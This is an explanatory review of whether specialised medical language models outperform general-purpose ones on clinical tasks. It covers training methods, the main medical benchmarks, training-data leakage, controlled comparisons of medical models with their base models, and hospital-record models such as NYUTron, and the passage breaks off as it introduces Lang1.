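# Specialised and general-purpose language models on clinical tasks: which perform better, and how to rule out training-data leakage

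## What is being compared: models, clinical tasks and tests

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Patients ask language models health questions, and doctors use them to draft notes and think through diagnoses. The best-known ones, including the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose models, which developers train on text of every kind. Other developers build specialised models (also called vertical domain models) by training them on medical text, either from the start or after general training. Researchers have disagreed for years about which type does better on clinical tasks. Part of the difficulty is that the evidence consists mostly of scores on tests, many of which have been on the public internet for years, where developers may have collected them as training text.

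### Making a model, and making it medical

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text, the pre-training corpus, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program guesses each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of guesses a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, the weights, to make the right tokens a little more likely. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 3.3 billion tokens for Google's BERT in 2018 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in 2026. It also points out that this procedure favours likely statements and does not guarantee true ones. Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training on examples of the task or of the wanted answers.

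A developer who wants a medical model can intervene at four points.

One option is to pre-train a model from scratch on medical text alone. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) did this in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* with PubMedBERT, a small BERT-type model, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. They trained it on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical articles. The main advantage is a vocabulary built from medical text. BERT's token list came from Wikipedia and books, so BERT breaks naloxone, the drug for opioid overdoses, into four meaningless fragments (na-lo-xon-e) and acetyltransferase into seven, while PubMedBERT has a single token for each.

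A less drastic method is continued pre-training, in which the developer takes a finished general-purpose model, the base model, and resumes its word-prediction training on medical text. BioBERT was built from BERT this way, and the more recent Me-LLaMA from Meta's LLaMA models. The new model keeps what the base model learned, but also its vocabulary, which fits medical text poorly. Gu and colleagues argued that starting from a general-purpose model does harm, and on their collection of 13 biomedical datasets PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch, scored 81.2 to BioBERT's 80.3. But BERT itself scored 76.1, so most of the gain came from training on medical text and little from starting from scratch. Starting from scratch is also less attractive today because PubMed's abstracts contain only a few billion words, while current pre-training corpora contain trillions of tokens.

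Fine-tuning on medical examples needs far less text. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on about 193,000 exam questions and 64 consumer health questions. They weighted the consumer questions to make up a quarter of the training mixture.

The remaining option leaves the weights unchanged and adds retrieval or written instructions. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Written instructions can tell the model how to reason, which sources to prefer and when to refuse. A clinical tool is a product for clinicians that combines a model, specialised or not, with search, sources and instructions. In 2026, researchers tested several such tools against frontier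 models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Developers combine these methods, so readers can tell little from the label "medical AI" about whether or how the weights were changed.

### Four kinds of clinical task

Exam questions describe a patient or ask for a fact, and offer a short list of answers. Open-ended advice questions have no such list. For example, a parent may ask whether a feverish toddler needs to go to hospital, and a good reply may have to ask a question in return. Note processing means extracting or summarising what a clinician has already written, such as the current drugs and doses in a discharge letter. Prediction from records means estimating whether something will happen, such as a patient returning to hospital within thirty days of going home. The later record shows whether the prediction was right, so no expert has to judge it. The usual score is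 the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who returned above a random one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Which model does better may well depend on which of these is used. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a suite of 30 medical benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or cases with a scoring method). On the tasks with checkable answers, mostly multiple-choice questions, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and the specialised Baichuan M3 came eighth. On the open-ended tasks, which they gave to fewer models, Baichuan M3 came third and Gemini came eighth.

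Some of this is a matter of which text a model has learned from. Hospital notes are terse, full of abbreviations and quite unlike journal prose. ClinicalBERT is BioBERT with further training on half a billion words of such notes, and on Gu and colleagues' benchmark, which they drew from the research literature, it scored 77.3, three points below BioBERT. More medical text made the model worse at that job. (Their benchmark had no tasks on hospital notes, where the order might have been different.)

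A model can also do well on exam questions but give poor advice. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) found that Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model, set a record on licensing-exam questions but wrote poor replies to ordinary health questions. Clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long answers to be in line with scientific consensus. Light tuning on a few examples produced the first Med-PaLM and raised the figure to 92.6%, about level with the clinicians' own answers at 92.9%. The share of answers that might lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%.

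Language models across the field score higher on tests of medical knowledge than on tests that imitate practice. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and reported that leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. The size of the gap is hard to measure because these ranges compare different kinds of score. For example, a score of 60% on HealthBench, one of the practice tests, means that a model earned 60% of the available points after deductions, not that it handled 60% of patients correctly.

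### The benchmarks that recur

MedQA is the test most papers quote. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected it from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most later work uses only the 12,723 American questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. A typical question is a long paragraph. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days; he recently had unprotected sex on a trip, his urine contains white blood cells, and the culture is negative. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the answer is chlamydia. The score is the percentage of right answers, and guessing would get about 25%. On a test of this size, a score in the mid-eighties has a sampling margin of about two points either way, which is wider than several of the gaps that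 papers have announced as records. All the questions were freely available online, and they were split at random into training and test sets; both facts matter later in this report.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) takes its questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. It has 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, far more than MedQA, but they are short, averaging about 13 tokens compared with 117 for MedQA's American questions. One asks which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. The score is again the percentage of correct answers. Pal and colleagues split their data more carefully than MedQA's makers did. They put mock tests in the training set and real exams in the development and test sets, then removed from the latter two any question that nearly duplicated another. Researchers commonly report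 results on the 4,183 development questions rather than on the test set.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading more than knowledge. Its questions come from the titles of research articles, for example whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model sees the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe from the reported results. In this example, 16% of the statin group developed atrial fibrillation against 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. The test set has 500 questions. A person working from the same shortened abstracts got 78.0%, and answering "yes" every time gets 55.2%. Singhal, Tu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors of strong models to faulty labels, so a difference of a point or two between scores above 80% means very little.

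HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers open-ended advice. By the account in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Most of the conversations are themselves the work of language models. The model under test writes the next reply, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the arithmetic. Each criterion $j$ of conversation $i$ carries a weight $w_{ij}$ between −10 and +10, negative for things a reply should not do, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. The score for the conversation is the points earned over the most that a reply could earn:

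$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},\,0)}$$

If a conversation has criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, a reply that meets the +10 criterion but also commits the −8 fault gets 2 points out of 15, or 13%. A reply scores below zero if its penalties exceed the points it earns. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

A model's HealthBench score also depends on which model grades its answers. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical models with auditable training, used Gemma-4-31B to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the subset of criteria that reflect physician consensus. These gaps are as large as many differences between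 models, so HealthBench scores from different judges are not comparable. Gemma's verdicts matched those of individual physicians slightly better than the physicians' verdicts matched each other's, so it is not obviously the worse judge.

### When the test is in the training text

Leakage, or contamination, occurs when a model has been trained on test material or can look it up during the test. A high score may then reflect memorisation of that material rather than generalisation, the ability to answer new questions, which the tester wanted to measure. Singhal, Tu and colleagues searched Med-PaLM 2's pre-training corpus for long matching passages and found 48 of the 100 questions in a widely used medical genetics test. Training on a benchmark's official training questions, as Med-PaLM 2's developers openly did, is not leakage as long as the test questions stay out, but it does give a model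 practice in that exam's style, which its rivals may lack.

### From PubMedBERT to Medprompt

Around 2020, the case for specialised models looked strong. Models were small, and those trained on biomedical text, such as BioBERT and PubMedBERT, beat general ones of the same size on most biomedical language tasks. Neither kind could pass a medical exam. The best system in the MedQA paper got 36.7% of the American questions right, and the best in the MedMCQA paper got 47% on that test.

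That changed with much larger models. In December 2022 Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no medical specialisation, scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that it scored more than 30 points above its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is about 60%. Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 took the lead that spring with 86.5% on MedQA. In November 2023 *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Microsoft, reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA without any change to its weights.

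Medprompt changes only how GPT-4 is prompted. GPT-4 first answers the benchmark's training questions and writes out its reasoning for each, and the software discards every case where the final answer is wrong. For each test question, the software then finds the five most similar remaining cases and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the majority answer counts. Of the gain over a bare prompt, about 3.4 points came from the written reasoning, about 2.2 from including any example questions, and another 2.2 from the voting. GPT-4's own explanations worked better as examples than those clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%, without the voting).

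So "no medical training" needs a qualification. The weights had no special medical training, but the method drew on some ten thousand MedQA training questions with their answers. Prompting also muddies the comparison with Med-PaLM 2, as the MedQA scores from the two teams' papers make plain:

| System | Weights specialised for medicine? | Prompting | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | Yes | Five fixed examples | 79.7% |
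| GPT-4 | No | Five fixed examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4-base (before fine-tuning for release) | No | Five fixed examples | 86.1% |
| Med-PaLM 2, variant tuned only on exam questions | Yes | Best of several methods | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | Medprompt | 90.2% |

With the same simple kind of prompt, the specialised model was never ahead. It set its record using an elaborate prompting scheme that ran the model 44 times per question, and it beat GPT-4-base by 0.4 points, or about five questions. A year later, the prompting hardly mattered either. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose model trained to reason before it answers, on the MedQA questions with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot). It scored 96.0%, which leaves later models almost no room to show a difference on this test.

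### Two questions to keep apart

GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and different base models, and the Medprompt study did not include a comparison of Med-PaLM 2 with plain PaLM 2 under the same prompts. Its result therefore cannot show that medical training is a waste of effort.

Comparisons of specialised and general-purpose models can address two different questions. The first is whether specialising a given model improves it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the training. Answering it requires comparing the specialised model with its own base model, using the same prompts and scoring. The second is whether the best specialised system beats the best general one, which matters to a hospital choosing a product. In that comparison, the model's size, its age and the software around it all count, because the hospital is buying the whole system. Warner and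 colleagues tested six recent medical models and found that medical tuning improved on the base models in nearly all cases, but general-purpose frontier models still ranked highest overall.

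## Further training on medical text: specialised models against their own base models

A medical model and its base model share the same size, architecture and original pre-training corpus, so a difference in score should reflect the added training. This makes comparing them the cleanest test of specialisation. The comparison also controls for leakage from the original corpus, because both models trained on any MedQA questions it contained. Test questions in the added medical text can still give the specialised model an advantage, because only that model has seen them.

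A prompt that happens to suit one model better, or luck on a small test, can still distort the comparison. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) controlled for both when comparing seven medical language models with their base models on exam questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to ten models and to clinical notes. These ten models came from seven families. The developers of three families had published no comparison with the base model, and none of the developers had tested whether their gains were larger than chance would produce.

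### How two accuracies become a win, a tie or a loss

Suppose a test has 500 questions. The base model gets 350 right (70%) and the medical model 365 (73%). Whether the three-point lead is more than chance depends on how often the two models disagree, which cannot be calculated from the accuracies alone.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the medical model got right, $c$ the number that only the base model got right, and $n$ the number of questions. The difference in accuracy is

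$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

If $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 45, this is 15/500, or 3 points. A paired bootstrap estimates how much that figure would wobble with a different sample of questions. The software draws 500 questions at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some turn up several times and others never. It works out the difference between the two models on this new set, then repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. On a test of this size it comes out close to

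$$\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-\hat d^{\,2}}{n}}$$

In the example, the interval runs from about −1 to +7 points. It includes zero, so the comparison counts as a tie. If the models agreed more often, with $b$ at 20 and $c$ at 5, the accuracies would still be 73% and 70%, but the interval would shrink to about +1.1 to +4.9 points. That would count as a win for the medical model because the whole interval is above zero, while an interval entirely below zero counts as a loss.

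A tie does not show that two models are equally good. Nine of the thirteen exam sets that Jeong and colleagues used are single subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, with 100 to 310 questions each. If two models disagree on a fifth of 100 questions, one must lead by about nine points to count as the winner. Wins and losses can also be wrong, though this is a smaller problem. The researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, so about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models would come out as a win or a loss.

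### Ten pairs

Jeong and colleagues chose a separate prompt for each model. They generated ten random layouts, which differed in details such as the brackets around the option letters, and added a default one. Pairing these 11 layouts with ten sets of three worked examples (3-shot prompting) gave 110 candidate prompts. Each model used the prompt that scored best for it on up to 500 questions kept apart from the test. If a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples.

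The table gives the 3-shot results as percentages of the benchmarks each model was tested on. The number in each model's name is how many billions of weights it has. The three Med42 models have no exam results because their developers had trained them on those exam datasets.

| Medical model | Base model | Added training text | Exam questions: win / tie / loss | Clinical notes: win / tie / loss |
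|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Undisclosed | 31 / 69 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Exam questions, flashcards, chat | – | 0 / 33 / 67 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | Exam questions, flashcards, chat | – | 67 / 33 / 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | Guidelines, PubMed articles | 0 / 69 / 31 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | Chat, PubMed articles, some MedQA | 0 / 64 / 36 | 0 / 33 / 67 |
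| Med42-v2-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Exam questions, flashcards, chat | – | 67 / 0 / 33 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | Undisclosed | 8 / 62 / 31 | 33 / 0 / 67 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | Guidelines, PubMed articles | 0 / 23 / 77 | 33 / 0 / 67 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | PubMed articles | 46 / 54 / 0 | 33 / 0 / 67 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | PubMed articles | 0 / 8 / 92 | 0 / 33 / 67 |

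On exam questions, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. On clinical notes, they won 26.7%, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. For the same seven models, the 2025 version gives 12.4% wins, 49.4% ties and 38.2% losses on exam questions. The earlier exam figures match an average of the seven models' rates, while the 2025 figures match the rates from pooling all 89 comparisons.

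The figures for notes rest on only 30 comparisons, ten models on three datasets. Two of the three datasets ask what an abbreviation means in a short snippet, and the third asks whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's record. Whole notes were too long to fit into the prompt alongside three examples. Without examples, Jeong and colleagues could use eight datasets, and the picture was less bleak:

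| How the models answered | Exam questions: win / tie / loss | Clinical notes: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, free text | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 |
| 3-shot, free text | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 |
| Zero-shot, option letters only | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| 3-shot, option letters only | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |
| After fine-tuning both models on the benchmark | 53.8 / 46.2 / 0 | 6.7 / 90.7 / 2.7 |

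In the free-text runs, a reply that repeated the list of options or named two of them counted as wrong. When the software restricted replies to an option letter, exam losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins hardly changed. Many of the losses therefore probably occurred because the medical models failed to give a usable answer, not because they knew less medicine than before.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the models learned something from the medical text. When both models in a pair were fine-tuned on a benchmark's own training questions, the medical model never lost to its base on exam questions and won more than half of the comparisons. The average gain was only 1.6 points, though, and on clinical notes nine in ten comparisons were ties.

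### Clinical documents and unfamiliar cases

Jeong and colleagues tested only questions with a fixed set of answers. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 medical models with their base models on six tasks closer to a clinician's paperwork. Three have short inputs: judging whether a statement follows from a note, summarising a patient's question and listing a patient's problems. The other three require the model to read long records or discharge summaries, for instance to assign billing codes from a list of more than 70,000.

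Their headline result is that 11 of the 12 medical models got worse, meaning that they scored lower than their base models on at least one of six tasks. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because if medical training did nothing and each task were a coin toss, 63 of every 64 models would decline on at least one task. Four models declined on all six, which is stronger evidence because it should happen by chance in only about one model in 64. Some of the drops were also very large. Med42-70B had gained 2.8 points in its developers' multiple-choice results, but it lost 7.6 points on the short tasks and 15.1 on the long ones. It scored 79 points below its base model on the part of the long-record test that checks whether a model says so when the record does not contain the answer. Several models made up billing codes by counting upwards from the previous one, and some repeated the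 same words in a loop.

Dada and colleagues did not tailor prompts to each model and gave no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences in their results are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Some of the larger differences seem to come from broken output. For example, Meditron-7B scored 2.4 on judging statements, a task with three possible answers where guessing would score about 33.

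In *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025) tested medical models on case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, which they chose because the models were unlikely to have seen them in fine-tuning. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% on the *JAMA* cases, about the same as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 65%. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on the *New England Journal* cases, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%.

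That last gap depends partly on which model counts as the base. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B's base is the plain Llama-3-8B, which Meta had not yet tuned to follow instructions. OpenBioLLM-8B mostly tied with that model on exam questions. Dada's and Dorfner's teams both compared it with the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned extensively. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), the preprint of Dorfner's study, similarly compares BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral, although BioMistral's base was the weaker version 0.1. Comparing with the Instruct version makes sense for someone choosing a model to download, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. Dada's and Dorfner's studies also confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, because they share authors, several models and the six clinical tasks.

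### Newer pairs

These models are all out of date. Llama 2 and the first Mistral came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and developers have since changed how they specialise models. More recent pairs of specialised and base models show fewer sharp drops in performance, but the gains are still small and uneven.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. Each model's score is its average over all tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, far below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 29.0. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, which its developers made from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), scored 41.0, while its base scored 41.6. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 40.8, slightly above Gemma 3 27B at 39.9, but chance could easily produce that gap (p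 = 0.12).

MedGemma is the most useful recent case because it has been compared with its base model in several independent tests. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's developers trained the 27-billion-parameter text model through distillation followed by reinforcement learning, with no continued pre-training. For the distillation, a larger general model answered the training questions of MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and four other sets, plus about 200,000 new questions it had generated. MedGemma was then trained to reproduce the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The developers reported that MedGemma beat Gemma 3 models of the same size on every set of medical text questions. However, MedGemma had been trained on the official training questions of several of those sets, and Gemma 3 had not had that extra round of training.

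On other kinds of test, specialised models sometimes score higher than their base models and sometimes lower. The scores for notes and laboratory reports come from Google's own *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The HIV scores come from *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* by Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026). They asked each model 63 open-ended questions, five times each, and had GPT-4o mark the answers against reference answers.

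| Test | Scale | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE, zero-shot | 0–100 | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| Questions about patient notes | % correct | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Laboratory reports, private set 2 | F1, 0–100 | 76 | 93 |
| Laboratory reports, private set 3 | F1, 0–100 | 66 | 74 |
| Laboratory reports, synthetic set | F1, 0–100 | 5 | 52 |
| Laboratory reports, public set | F1, 0–100 | 69 | 89 |
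| HIV questions, knowledge | 0–5 | 4.38 | 3.94 |
| HIV questions, reasoning | 0–5 | 3.87 | 3.51 |

F1 combines the share of a report's values that the model found with the share of the values it gave that were right. The 0.4-point lead on the patient notes is about four questions out of 962. The HIV lead is larger, and because those questions were open-ended, practice at picking options cannot fully explain it. But that lead comes from only 63 questions, 52 of them based on reworded licensing-exam material, and all the models got the same instructions. MedGemma lost on all four sets of laboratory reports, though the public set contains only 14 images.

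Other medical models did not repeat MedGemma's success on the HIV questions. Med42-v2-70B and Meditron3-70B both scored below Llama 3.3-70B, a newer model from the same family as their bases. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of research articles, also found little advantage for medical training. MedGemma and Gemma 3 scored about the same, and most differences between pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. In the one clear difference, the general Qwen3-8B outscored the medical II-Medical-8B.

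Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model with 32 billion weights, scored 38.3 in BRIDGE when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the highest score of any medical model. It was also the strongest medical model on Chinese text. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.3 under the same prompting. Wu and colleagues did not compare Baichuan-M2 with its base model, so its rank is little evidence of what its medical training added.

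Continued pre-training has produced clearer gains in German. For *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues filtered 7.3 million medical documents, about 5 billion words, out of a large German web collection. They further trained three general models on this text for two passes, then merged each result with the original model by blending their weights. The average score on four sets of German medical questions rose from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, gained less, rising from 71.9% to 74.9%.

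Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini choose between pairs of open-ended answers. The adapted Qwen model beat its base in 66% of comparisons and lost in 33%. The adapted model with 24 billion weights scored higher than its base on the multiple-choice questions, but its open-ended answers lost to the base model's more often than they won. The adapted Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for its base. The study used machine-translated questions and no hospital documents, so it shows gains in German medical knowledge and advice but does not test whether the adapted models are better at reading notes.

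These newer results are more favourable to medical training than those of Jeong and Dada. They agree with those of Warner and colleagues, in which nearly all of six recent medical models improved on their base models. Most of the tests in which medical training helped were tests of medical knowledge. It helped much less, or did harm, when the model had to work through a document.

### Why the gains are small

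Some of the gains that developers reported were artefacts of how the models were compared. On one exam set, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel-70B and its base, Llama-2-70B, gave the same instruction, but Clinical-Camel's put asterisks around the word "Question" and Llama-2's put hash signs in front of it. When Jeong and colleagues used the prompts that worked best for Clinical-Camel on both models, its share of wins on exam questions rose from zero to 54.5% and its share of losses fell to zero. They also found that, across all the exam sets, medical models won 70.5% of zero-shot comparisons when prompts were tuned only for the medical models and any lead counted as a win, but 9.4% when each model had its own prompt and a lead had to be statistically significant. These differences in method explain inflated claims in earlier papers quite well, but they cannot explain why some models performed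 far worse than their bases.

Another likely reason is that the base models had already been trained on much of the medical literature. Nearly all the medical models in Jeong's comparison were trained mainly on PubMed articles, and widely used pre-training collections such as the Pile and S2ORC often include PubMed already. The training data for most base models are secret, so nobody outside the company can check, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. In the fine-tuning experiment, medical models with a Llama 3 base tended to win less often than those with a Llama 2 base. Google's developers added no further text-only medical data when they pre-trained MedGemma's smaller version, because they considered Gemma's original mixture already large and general. The German result also fits if German medical text was scarcer in the original corpora, but Doll and colleagues did not measure that.

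Overlap in training text would explain why specialised models tie with their base models, but not why they sometimes do worse. The best-supported explanation for the losses is forgetting. Continued pre-training changes the same weights that hold everything the model learned before, and training on journal articles does not reward it for following instructions or for stopping once it has answered. The resulting model may have slightly more medical knowledge but be much worse at doing what the user asked. The repetition loops and invented codes that Dada and colleagues found fit this explanation, as does the finding that the specialised models lost less often when software forced the models to choose a letter.

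Wu and colleagues supply further evidence. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1, some of the largest improvements among the 95 models. Five randomly chosen examples could not have taught the models much medicine. More likely, they showed the models what sort of answer to give, which the models had either forgotten or never learned. (Meditron's base had no instruction tuning to forget.)

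Developers can reduce forgetting with little compute by merging models, and the only model in Dada and colleagues' comparison that improved on all six tasks was a merged version of BioMistral. Merging did not fully prevent forgetting in the adapted German models, which mixed languages and gave long-winded answers. MedGemma's developers mixed general data back into the pre-training of the smaller version and reused Gemma's post-training recipe with medical data added. They reported that MedGemma kept Gemma's general abilities. Its poor scores on laboratory reports suggest that some loss may still have occurred, but an unsuitable prompt could also explain them, since the developers found that changing prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores.

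Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models do badly on clinical text because they learned from biomedical literature rather than patient records, which would make training on hospital records the obvious remedy. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models checked whether research articles on clinical trials contained the details they should. The medical models BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM had trained on this kind of text, yet they still did worse than their general counterparts. Most of the criteria only required finding information in the text, which general models already did well.

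There is better evidence that the added data should match the task. The first MedGemma with 4 billion weights did worse than Gemma 3 of the same size on three non-public sets of laboratory reports, though not on a fourth, public set. For version 1.5, Google added training documents from the same collections as the three non-public sets, but kept the test documents themselves out. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives scores on those sets that rose from 78 to 91, from 50 to 71 and from 25 to 64, compared with Gemma 3's 84, 61 and 41. On the public set, which was not among the listed training data, MedGemma's score stayed at 85.

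Finally, many medical models are built on old base models. Adapting a general model takes months, and a better one may be out by the time the work is finished. Mistral 0.2 with ordinary instruction tuning outscored the merged BioMistral, which was built from version 0.1, on all six of Dada and colleagues' tasks. Wu and colleagues give outdated bases as one reason why medical models rank low in BRIDGE. An old base explains why a medical model ranks below current general models, but not why it would lose to its own base. It also affects the decision to specialise, because the next general release may erase a gain of two or three points.

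### When the model must be small and run on site

The case for further training is strongest where a hospital cannot use the best general models. Data-protection rules or local policy may forbid sending patient records to an outside company, and the hospital's own computers may only be able to run a model with a few billion weights. Small models also have more to gain. In Doll and colleagues' study, adaptation cut the gap between the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and the general 24-billion-weight Mistral from 12.9 points to 6.7 on the German questions. When GPT-4.1-mini compared their open-ended answers, the small model's share of wins rose from 9% to 31%. Despite this large improvement, the bigger general model was still clearly better, so a hospital with the hardware to run it would do better to choose it.

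Small models can gain even more on a narrow task. The 4-billion-weight MedGemma rose from 67.6% to 89.6% on questions about synthetic patient records after Google added examples of such questions to its training, almost matching the 27-billion-weight version's 90.5%. But Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of about the same size, scored 87.3% on that test. It also beat MedGemma 1.5 4B on MedQA (76.8% to 69.1%) and on questions about real patient notes (90.6% to 80.4%). A hospital that needs a small model should therefore try the newest general ones on its own documents before it pays for medical training. Dorfner and colleagues suggest retrieval as another alternative, since it carries no risk of forgetting.

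## Training on hospital records: prediction and note processing

Most of the medical models compared so far were trained on journal articles, which their base models had probably been trained on already. Privacy rules keep hospital records off the public internet, however, so general-purpose models have been trained on very few of them. These records also contain facts that no textbook does, such as which patients came back within a month and which bills the insurer refused to pay. Specialised training should therefore be most likely to help on tasks that depend on such records.

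Few researchers could test this idea, because the main public collection of hospital notes, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital in Boston. In an encouraging early result, Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* that clinical models with 345 million weights clearly beat much larger general models on hospital notes. However, they fine-tuned the small models and gave the large ones only instructions and a few examples in the prompt. The same imbalance appears in later studies.

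### From NYUTron to Lang1

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has gone furthest in training on its own records. Its first model, NYUTron, is a BERT-type encoder, which takes in a whole text at once and returns a label or a score instead of writing a reply. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained it on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of five predictions (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023). Its AUROC ranged from 0.787 for length of stay to 0.949 for deaths in hospital. On four of the tasks, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than that of conventional models they built from structured data such as age and heart rate. In a test on 20 discharge summaries, NYUTron identified 82% of the patients who would return to hospital, while the median of six physicians identified half. NYUTron and the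 median physician each wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who did not return. Twenty cases are too few to show that NYUTron is better than physicians.

NYUTron had only 109 million weights and needed a separate copy for each task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, Lang1, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. Like ChatGPT's models, Lang1 is a decoder, which predicts each token from the ones before it.

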